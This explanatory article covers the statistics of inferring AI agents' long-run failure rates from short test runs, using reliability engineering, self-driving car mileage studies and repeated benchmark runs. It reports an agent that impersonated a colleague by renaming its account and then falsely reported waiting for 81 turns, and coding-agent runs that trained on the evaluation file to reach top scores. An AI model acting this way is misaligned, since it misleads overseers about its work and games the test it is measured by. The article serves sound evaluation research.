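# Estimating the long-run behaviour of AI systems from short test runs, and how many runs this takes

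## The quantities to be estimated and the basic sample-size arithmetic

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, receives the result, and chooses again until the work ends. Developers usually test agents in runs of minutes or hours, then deploy them for much longer or in much larger numbers. Anyone who relies on those tests is extrapolating beyond what has been observed. Makers of memory chips and doctors reporting on new surgical procedures have long faced the same problem, and most of the arithmetic below comes from their fields.

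A company might want an agent to look after its servers unsupervised for 30 days, or 720 hours. So far it has tested the agent only in one-hour runs, and nothing went wrong in any of them. How much the company can learn about the month from these tests depends on how many it ran, what it wants to rule out, and several assumptions that one-hour tests cannot check.

### Two kinds of failure, and two ways to outgrow a test

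The company might worry about task failure, where the servers are not in the state it asked for on day 30. Or it might worry about misbehaviour, where the agent does something its developer or user did not want, such as deleting a customer's data, whether or not the servers end up running. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) formalise the difference in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. A task is complete if the final state meets the goal. A run complies with policy only if the final state meets the goal and the agent had authority for every action it took.

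Their running example comes from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent both failed its task and misbehaved, but either can easily happen alone. For example, an agent that gives up in its first hour has failed its task but will probably do little damage in the remaining 719 hours.

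Errors also add up differently for the two targets. An agent can often repair a badly formed command and still finish the job, so its chance of completing a long task depends partly on how well it recovers. But it cannot take back a disclosure of private data, and a single act of serious misbehaviour like this anywhere in the deployment counts as a failure.

A deployment can involve more runs than its tests did, or longer ones. If developers test an assistant in a thousand one-hour runs and customers then start a million one-hour runs, every hour of deployment still falls within the length that testers have observed. The 30-day agent keeps running for 719 hours after a one-hour test would have ended, so the company also has to ask whether the agent behaves in hour 400 as it does in hour 1.

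The length of a run also needs a unit. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. Other researchers count machine time, or the time a person would need for the same work. These measures can differ a lot. The Alex Turner run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only two changes reached anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty, so a run is sometimes long only because the agent kept failing. The 30-day example uses machine hours throughout. Exposure means the total amount of operation observed across all runs, so 100 one-hour runs make 100 hours of exposure.

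### Hazard rate and survival probability

Reliability engineers use two quantities to describe how failures are distributed over time. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that a run reaches length t without a failure. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next.

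To survive 720 hours, the agent must survive the first hour, then the second hour given that it survived the first, and so on. Survival is therefore a product:

S(720) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h₇₂₀)

This holds for any agent. If the chance of failing is the same number p in every hour (or at every step), whatever happened before, then all the factors are equal, and survival over n of them is

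S(n) = (1 − p)^n

A small hourly chance of failure becomes a large one over a 30-day run. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 per hour, the probability of completing all 720 hours is 0.999^720, or about 0.49, so slightly more than half of runs would fail. At 1 in 100 per hour, fewer than one run in a thousand would reach the end.

In continuous time the product becomes an exponential, S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where the cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard rate added up from the start to time t. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, then S(t) = e^(−λt), which engineers call the exponential model. It agrees closely with (1 − p)^n when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then almost exactly −p.

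If the company wants a 30-day run to fail less than 5% of the time, e^(−720λ) must exceed 0.95, so the failure rate λ must be below about 0.00007 per hour. That is an average of one failure in roughly 14,000 hours, or 19 months, of continuous operation.

### What a failure-free record shows

Suppose the testers carry out n independent runs and none of them fails. The true failure chance p need not be zero, since the testers may have been lucky. If it were p, a clean record would turn up with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual way to limit the role of luck is to find the p at which that probability drops to 5%:

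(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The value of p that solves the equation is the 95% upper confidence bound, because any larger p would result in no failures less than one time in twenty. After n runs without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, since ln(0.05) is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples above 30 to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. AI researchers now use it to plan tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a harmful answer, and that ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, allots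 a few hundred runs per condition to support the claim that agents cause damage less than 1% of the time. Lower confidence requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies, needs about 45 failure-free episodes to certify a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence.

For the 30-day agent, ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) is 58.4. It therefore takes 59 full 30-day runs with no failures to show with 95% confidence that such a run fails less than 5% of the time.

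The 95% means that the method covers the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, not that this particular agent has a 95% probability of being safe. A clean record also gives very little information about rates far below 1/n. Kaur illustrates this with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. For someone undecided between that rate and half of it, a clean result would multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

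A zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US Air Force Institute of Technology planning guide, criticises the rule for giving testers no control over the chance of passing a system that should pass, and recommends that this chance usually be at least 80%. Suppose the 30-day agent's true failure rate is 1% of runs, a fifth of what the company allows. It would complete 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. If the test allows one failure, it needs 93 runs, and the agent's chance of passing rises to 76%.

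NIST tabulates the same trade-off for continuous operation. To show at 95% confidence that the average time between failures exceeds some target, the test must last 3.00 times the target with no failures allowed, 4.74 times with one and 6.30 times with two. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before starting. If the tester instead keeps adding runs until the bound looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

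### Estimating the rate itself

A bound only shows that a rate lies below some value. Sometimes the company needs the rate itself, for instance to decide whether a new version of the agent is better than the old one. With k failures in n independent runs the natural estimate is k/n, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(np)). Landing within a fraction r of the true rate, at 95% confidence, therefore takes about

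n ≈ 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

For a precision of ±20% and a small p, this comes to about 96/p.

The 1/p has a simple source. The product np is the expected number of failures, and for rare failures the relative error depends on almost nothing else. A precision of ±20% takes about 96 observed failures, however rare they are, and if one run in 1/p fails, collecting 96 of them takes 96/p runs. NIST makes the same point about hardware: precision improves with the square root of the number of failures, and the number of units on test matters only through the failures it yields. By that standard 5 failures among 10 units are worth more than 2 failures among 1,000. (This is true of relative precision. In absolute terms the thousand units pin the rate down far more tightly.)

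| True or target failure rate per run | Failure-free runs to show the rate is lower, 95% confidence | Runs to estimate the rate within ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 1,800 |
| 1% | 299 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 960,000 |

Comparing two systems also takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per system.

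### Replacing 30-day runs with one-hour runs

Fifty-nine full runs add up to 42,480 machine hours. The company can run all 59 side by side, but it still has to wait 30 days for the answer. If the hazard rate is constant, it can use one-hour runs instead. A 5% failure chance over 720 hours corresponds to about 0.0071% per hour, for which the zero-failure formula gives 42,051 failure-free one-hour runs. The total hours are nearly the same, differing only because 58.4 full runs round up to 59. NIST states the general rule that, under the exponential model, one tool operating for 1,000 hours is equivalent to ten tools operating for 100 hours each.

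With a thousand copies of the agent running at once, the company could finish the one-hour runs in under two days. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total running time required. Smaller test programmes fall far short of that total. A thousand one-hour runs without a failure are still consistent with a 30-day failure chance of up to 88%.

The same arithmetic applies when a deployment grows by adding runs. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in a deployment is below 5%, testers need about 58 times as much failure-free operation as the deployment will contain. For a million one-hour runs, that means about 58 million hours of testing. Even a company that would accept a 50% chance of a failure needs more than four times as much failure-free operation as the deployment will contain. Hardware engineers often avoid such long tests by testing at unusually high stress,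 so that failures come sooner. NIST notes that they then need a model relating failures under stress to failures in normal use.

One-hour runs also cannot reveal failures that start later, however many runs the company collects. Suppose the agent's notes outgrow its working memory after ten hours, and only then does it begin to delete files it should keep. The company could collect 42,000 clean one-hour runs and learn nothing about this failure, because each run ends nine hours too early. In the product of 720 factors above, one-hour runs from a fresh start estimate only the first factor, and assuming a constant hazard means assuming that the other 719 are equal to it.

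Milder departures from a constant rate matter nearly as much. The Weibull model, a common alternative, has the cumulative hazard grow as a power of time, t^k, and k = 1 gives the exponential model. After 42,051 one-hour runs without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure within 30 days is 5% if k = 1 and 75% if k = 1.5. If k = 2, the same runs are compatible with near-certain failure. If the hazard falls over time, the constant-rate bound is conservative. With k = 0.5, for example, the bound is only 0.2%. The company cannot tell which k applies from one-hour runs without failures.

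Samaniego and Chong (1999), in *On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests Based on Exponential Life Testing*, warn that shortening a test by adding units "can yield highly misleading results" when the exponential model is wrong. They describe a 1961 analysis by Zelen and Dannemiller of a test on 28 units that ended at the fourteenth failure. The test was designed to have at most a 10% chance of accepting units with an average life of 500 hours as 1,000-hour units. The actual chance was 46% when the Weibull shape parameter k was 1.5, and 98.5% when k was 3.

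NIST reports that most hardware follows a "bathtub" curve, in which the hazard rate starts high, falls to a low level where it stays for a long time, and rises again as parts wear out. Nobody has established a comparable curve for AI agents. Chen and colleagues list it as an open problem whether reliability on long tasks follows any general predictive theory.

The difference between a long run and repeated short ones also depends on how much progress a failure erases. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of dangerous capabilities, where the agent's success is the bad outcome. In their example, the dangerous task has four milestones, and testers start the agent ten times at each one without a single success. They then calculate how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might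 exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. From the same test results, they get 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. The limit is lower in the second case because the agent's four successes no longer have to come in a row.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

Replacing 59 long runs with 42,000 one-hour runs assumes a constant hazard. The calculation also depends on independence, on testing and deployment presenting the same distribution of situations, and on testers recognising every failure.

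Independence fails when runs, or steps within a run, share a cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a minimal example in which an agent's attempts all succeed if a hidden condition, fixed at the start of the run, holds, and all fail otherwise. If the condition holds with probability r, single attempts from fresh starts succeed at rate r. Assuming independence would put the probability of two successes in a row within a run at r², but it is actually r, which is a hundred times larger when r = 1%. Shared causes also reduce the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that prompts written in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts.

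The same-distribution assumption is harder to fix, because more runs do not help. A clean test record puts no limit on the failure rate for kinds of input that the tests hardly ever included. When Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic, but not how closely they match the prompts of real attackers, which may matter more. For an agent on day 20, the assumption concerns circumstances as much as inputs, because the agent has largely produced the files, messages and half-finished work it has to deal with.

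The assumption that reviewers catch every failure is the easiest to overlook. If they catch only half, showing that fewer than 5% of 30-day runs fail takes 119 clean runs instead of 59. If they never catch one particular kind of failure, no number of clean runs can rule it out. Short tests make this worse, because a run can go wrong well before anyone could notice. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of the failure in 95 failed agent runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its first visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. These figures depend on the model's judgement and cover only runs already known to have failed. Still, many of those runs, if stopped a third of the way through, would have contained the fault but been recorded as successes.

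## Self-driving cars: how many failure-free miles a safety claim needs

In 2016, when Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, two researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The required sample size was therefore known before anyone had collected the sample. Engineers had worked out most of the reasoning by 1993 for the software that flies aircraft, which has to fail far less often than a car.

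### Testing software for one failure in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail in at most one in a billion ten-hour missions. If its failure rate is constant, a system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years to produce the first failure. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

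Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Engineers often test a program until it fails, remove the bug, start again, and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% to less than 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The quickest of the six programs would need 45,000 years for its last bug.

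This is because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose total test time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while its estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli did find one kind of system that testers can check quickly, a system that rarely receives input. If it receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs per second, so testers have no idle periods to skip.

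These calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same throughout a mission. Butler and Finelli note that if it changes, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, after putting the system into a random state typical of that point. For the 30-day agent, that would mean starting tests with the files and half-finished work typical of day 5, day 20 and so on, which requires even more testing than if the chance of failure were constant.

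### How far ahead a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe about a system's future after watching it run for t hours without a failure. They took a Bayesian approach, in which the observer describes their beliefs about the unknown hazard rate λ with a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it on the test result.

Suppose the hazard rate is constant over time and the observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible. A system with hazard rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so after a clean test the plausibility of each λ is proportional to e^(−λt). Scaled to add up to 1, this becomes t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving s more hours is e^(−λs), averaged over those updated beliefs:

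P(survive s more) = ∫₀^∞ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

After t hours without failure, then, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. For example, a 50% chance of surviving a further billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. The chance of surviving another 100t hours is 1/101, or about 1%.

For the 30-day agent, 1,000 failure-free hours would give a 58% chance of getting through the next 720 without a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 13,680 failure-free hours, about a third of the 42,000 calculated earlier. Fewer hours are needed because the claim is weaker. The 13,680 hours make the observer's overall estimate of the survival chance 95%, whereas the earlier calculation was for 95% confidence that the chance was at least 95%.

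The answer also depends on the prior, and the further ahead the prediction reaches, the more it depends on it. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a whole family of priors (the gamma distributions), with two parameters a and b:

P(survive s more) = ((b + t) / (b + t + s))^a

The uniform prior has a = 1 and b = 0, and gives a 1% chance of surviving another 100t hours. Setting a = ½ gives more weight to low hazard rates and raises that chance to 10%, while a = 2 lowers it to 0.01%. The chance of surviving another t hours is 50% with a = 1, 71% with a = ½ and 25% with a = 2. So observers who see the same test and differ moderately about the near future can differ a thousandfold about the distant future.

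The parameter b works like hours of failure-free operation that the observer credits to the system before testing starts. Suppose an observer with a = 1 is willing to test for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that the system will then run for another million hours without failing. They need b = 999,000, so nearly all of their confidence has to come from sources other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers could usually justify such a strong prior. A good track record, for example, helps only a little. If a development method has produced ten systems and all ten met their target, an observer who began with no opinion should give the eleventh an 11/12 chance of meeting its target.

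### The mileage calculated at RAND

*Driving to Safety*, by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, starts from the record of human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

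As with the 30-day agent, a good system could easily fail this zero-failure test. A car with half the death rate of human driving would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far the cars would have to drive if some deaths occur. To estimate the death rate within ±20%, the fleet must record 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are in fact 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 11 billion miles. The same calculations for injuries and crashes give much smaller numbers:

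| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, no failures seen | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known within ±20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, 80% chance of detection | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

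The times in years are for the same fleet of 100 cars. Recomputing the figures from the rates and formulas gives the same results. Smaller improvements take many more miles to detect. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the test would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

The death rate with human drivers, which is the standard for comparison, would also change during a test this long. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mainly because vehicles became safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot establish the safety of their self-driving cars through test driving alone before selling them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many of them are on the roads.

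Specialists have generally accepted the argument. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini says the RAND conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. He points out that it assumes neither the car nor the way it is used changes.

### Adding evidence from outside the road test

Companies usually have other evidence. They run simulations, and they may fit a simple backup system that stops the car safely and is easier to verify than the main software. A Bayesian can put this evidence into the prior, but a full prior assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody has beliefs that detailed. People instead choose a mathematically convenient distribution, which adds assumptions they cannot defend. When the test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

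In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest final confidence in the safety claim.

In the main example, the company aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, meaning one death in about 9 billion miles. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. The claim to be shown is only that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

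If nobody dies in testing, the worst prior is easy to describe. It puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, which is the highest death rate that still meets it. The other 10% goes just above the human rate, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are

(θ / (1 − θ)) × e^(n(p − ε))

where θ is the initial confidence, p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the goal. With θ = 0.9 the odds start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, which takes 69 million clean miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who gives the goal only a 10% chance starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million. One who starts at even odds needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, though the two kinds of "95% confidence" mean different things.

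The 206 million miles saved in the first case come entirely from the initial 90%, so the claim is only as good as the reasons for that number. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim stronger than the original goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it, apart from a physical limit of one death in 10^15 miles set by things like tyre failures.

Deaths during testing make the method much more demanding. Suppose the cars cause 43 deaths and the company wants to show that they are still 20% safer than people. A uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles, and conservative Bayesian inference with the same 90% belief requires 79 billion. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the physical limit, in effect an almost perfect car, which 43 deaths almost rule out. The method has to allow for this prior because the assessor never said how safe a car that meets the goal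 would be.

### What a given mileage can show

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and were involved in 11 crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. Two caused injuries and none caused a death. Over that distance, human drivers would average about one reported injury and 0.014 deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison by Blanco and colleagues, which suggested that the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

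Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. At human rates, 20 million miles would produce about 38 reported crashes and 15 reported injuries, enough for a meaningful comparison if the cars are much safer or much more dangerous than people. It would produce only 0.2 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have an 80% chance of driving that far without a death. A record without deaths would show only that the death rate was below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

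A fleet whose true crash, injury and death rates are all half the human ones needs about 10 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that its rate of reported crashes is below the human one. It needs about 25 million miles to show the same for reported injuries and 1.8 billion for deaths. (These figures use exact probabilities, because the approximation behind RAND's table is poor when the expected number of events is small.) A fleet with 100 million miles could therefore have very clear results on injuries and almost none on deaths. Even if it had caused no deaths, its death rate could still be 2.7 times the human one.

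An assessor using these figures must first decide which miles count. Kalra and Paddock note that companies nearly always tested with a trained operator ready to take over, so a clean record partly reflects the operator's skill. Companies can reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention, but then the result depends on the reconstruction. The human rate Kalra and Paddock used also covers every kind of vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Leaving motorcycles out lowers the human rate, which raises the mileage needed to show that a car matches it.

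The choice of test routes also affects the measured failure rate. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of situations a self-driving car will meet. Any measured failure rate therefore approximates the rate in real use.

### Counting injuries and crashes instead of deaths

Because deaths are so rare, an obvious way to reduce the miles needed is to count a more frequent event. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries and 174 reported crashes for every death. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers on injuries instead of deaths therefore takes about a seventieth of the miles.

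To draw a conclusion about deaths from injury counts, the assessor has to assume that injuries and deaths occur in the same proportion for self-driving cars as for human drivers. That may not be true, because self-driving cars never get drunk or tired and may make mistakes that people do not. If they caused half as many injuries per mile but each was twice as likely to be fatal, the number of deaths per mile would not change. Checking the proportion directly would require counting deaths, and estimating it within ±20% would take roughly the 96 deaths that injury counts were supposed to make unnecessary. Injury counts are still valuable because injuries matter too, but they are weaker evidence about deaths.

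Minor events are also harder to count consistently. The human rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles covers only reported crashes, and Kalra and Paddock give an estimate of 382 that includes unreported ones. A company that recorded every scrape could therefore look twice as dangerous as human drivers even if it was equally safe. Google's 11 crashes give a rate of about 850 per 100 million miles, but seven were too minor to require a report to the state's motor vehicle department. Counting only the other four lowers the rate to about 310, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 80 to 790, which includes both human rates.

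Companies can also count disengagements, when control passes from the car to the human driver. These are even more frequent but less directly related to deaths. Their number can fall because the car has improved or because its drivers have become more reluctant to step in. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts of the disengagement rate useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

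Testers also can't easily shorten the testing by raising the stress on the system, as hardware engineers do. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails on specific, unobvious combinations of events, so testers often have no equivalent of a heavier load to apply.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

A company that needs 275 million miles will almost certainly change its software before it has driven them. Strictly, the miles driven before the change are then evidence only about the old software. Littlewood and Strigini had already raised this problem for bug fixes. A fix usually helps, but it can also introduce a new fault of any severity. They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

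Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful if the change is small. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to cover this case. The assessor now states one more belief, which is how confident they are that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In the example, the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles that it needed, and the company wants to make the same claim for the new version:

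| Confidence that the new version is at least as safe | Further clean miles needed | Time for RAND's fleet of 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | about 19 million | about 10 months |
| 80% | about 170 million | nearly 8 years |

In the last row, the new version needs far more testing than the old one did, even though the assessor thinks it is probably at least as safe. This is because the two assessments start from different beliefs. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its very strict goal, but the only belief they have stated about the new version is that it is 80% likely to be no worse than the old one.

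A very long clean record for the old version can even increase the testing that the new one needs. At first, clean miles on the old version support the new one too, because they suggest that both are safe. After enough of them, the old version looks so safe that the main remaining doubt is whether the update made the car worse, and only miles driven by the new version can settle that. The same model applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city, but the confidence is then about how safe the car is on the new roads compared with the old ones.

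## Coding agents run many times on the same benchmark: how noisy a failure rate is

Testers can run a coding agent on the same task, starting from the same files, as many times as they like. This lets them see how much the measured failure rate varies when neither the agent nor the test has changed. Cars can't be tested this way on the road, because traffic and weather differ from trip to trip.

### Ten rounds of the same 500 tasks

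Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues where automated tests decide whether the agent succeeded. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model with two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. One was their own minimal nano-agent, and the other was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it.

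They also tested each of these six agents at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Below, a "round" means one attempt at every task.

Researchers usually report a single round. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of its ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks. The standard deviation between rounds ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two rounds of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, so a published 2-point gain is weak evidence of progress if each agent was run for only one round.

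Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six agents, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still change the model's output. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate on nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference came at the fifth token (a word or piece of a word), or at the 56th with the temperature set to zero. In one pair of zero-temperature runs, Qwen3-32B produced 93 identical tokens before their wording diverged. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

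Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, because early differences have more time to grow. That is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones. Their scaffolds also never shortened or summarised the conversation, which many agents must do on long tasks.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If σ is the standard deviation between rounds and Δ is the true difference between two agents, the number of rounds per agent that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is

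n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated it for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had observed:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 rounds | 36 rounds | 51 rounds |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each round contains 500 runs, so detecting a one-point gain at the median σ takes 18,000 runs of each agent. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed.

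The formula needs a good value of σ, and ten rounds give only a rough one. If σ is measured at 1.5 points from ten rounds, its 95% confidence interval is about 1.0 to 2.7 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends calculating the variance of the repeated results on each task and averaging over tasks, instead of comparing the rounds' total scores. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five rounds, where every attempt had a 50% chance of success, the variance of this estimate was about 1/500 that of the estimate from total scores.

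A team that cares about only one task can't average over others. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 spread between the six averages. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs each.

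Small samples are even worse at revealing misbehaviour. Ten of those 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the labelled evaluation file. At that rate, three runs would contain no violation about 91% of the time. The ten runs included the seven highest scores, so a team that kept only its best result would tend to keep a rule-breaking run if it had one.

Large differences between agents still show up despite the noise. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, reports three rounds for each of eight agents. The top agent's score moved from 32.7% to 40.2% between rounds, but it came first in all three, and another agent came last in all three. Only agents with similar scores changed places.

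### Variation between tasks and between runs

Repeating the same 500 tasks leaves out another source of error, which is that a different set of tasks might have been easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of success on task i. The between-task variance B is the variance of pᵢ across tasks. The within-task variance W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single success-or-failure result. For M tasks with n runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

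Var = B/M + W/(Mn)

Each task contributes one draw of pᵢ however many times the agent runs it, so the first term does not contain n, and additional runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose the agent always solves half of a benchmark's 50 tasks and solves the other half 40% of the time. Its average success rate is 70%. Every pᵢ is 0.3 away from that average, so B = 0.09, and W is the average of 0 and 0.24, or 0.12.

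| Runs per task | Standard error for the wider population of tasks | Standard error for these 50 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 4.2 | 0 |

Repeating the same tasks ten times as often reduces the error for the wider population of tasks by less than a third, and no number of repeats brings it below 4.2 points. Using the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks would reduce it to 2.0 points. But tasks that take hours or days are expensive to build, so benchmarks such as the suite used by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, contain few of them.

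A claim about only the benchmark itself, such as "this agent solves 70% of these 50 tasks", can leave out the between-task term. Such a claim may be enough for a company whose agent repeats a fixed list of jobs. The term is needed for claims about software work in general and for predictions of how often an agent will fail on untested jobs.

Pooling all runs as if each were a new task can make the standard error far too small. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, Microsoft, November 2026) tests this in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. Pooling gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while keeping the runs grouped by task gave 7.3.

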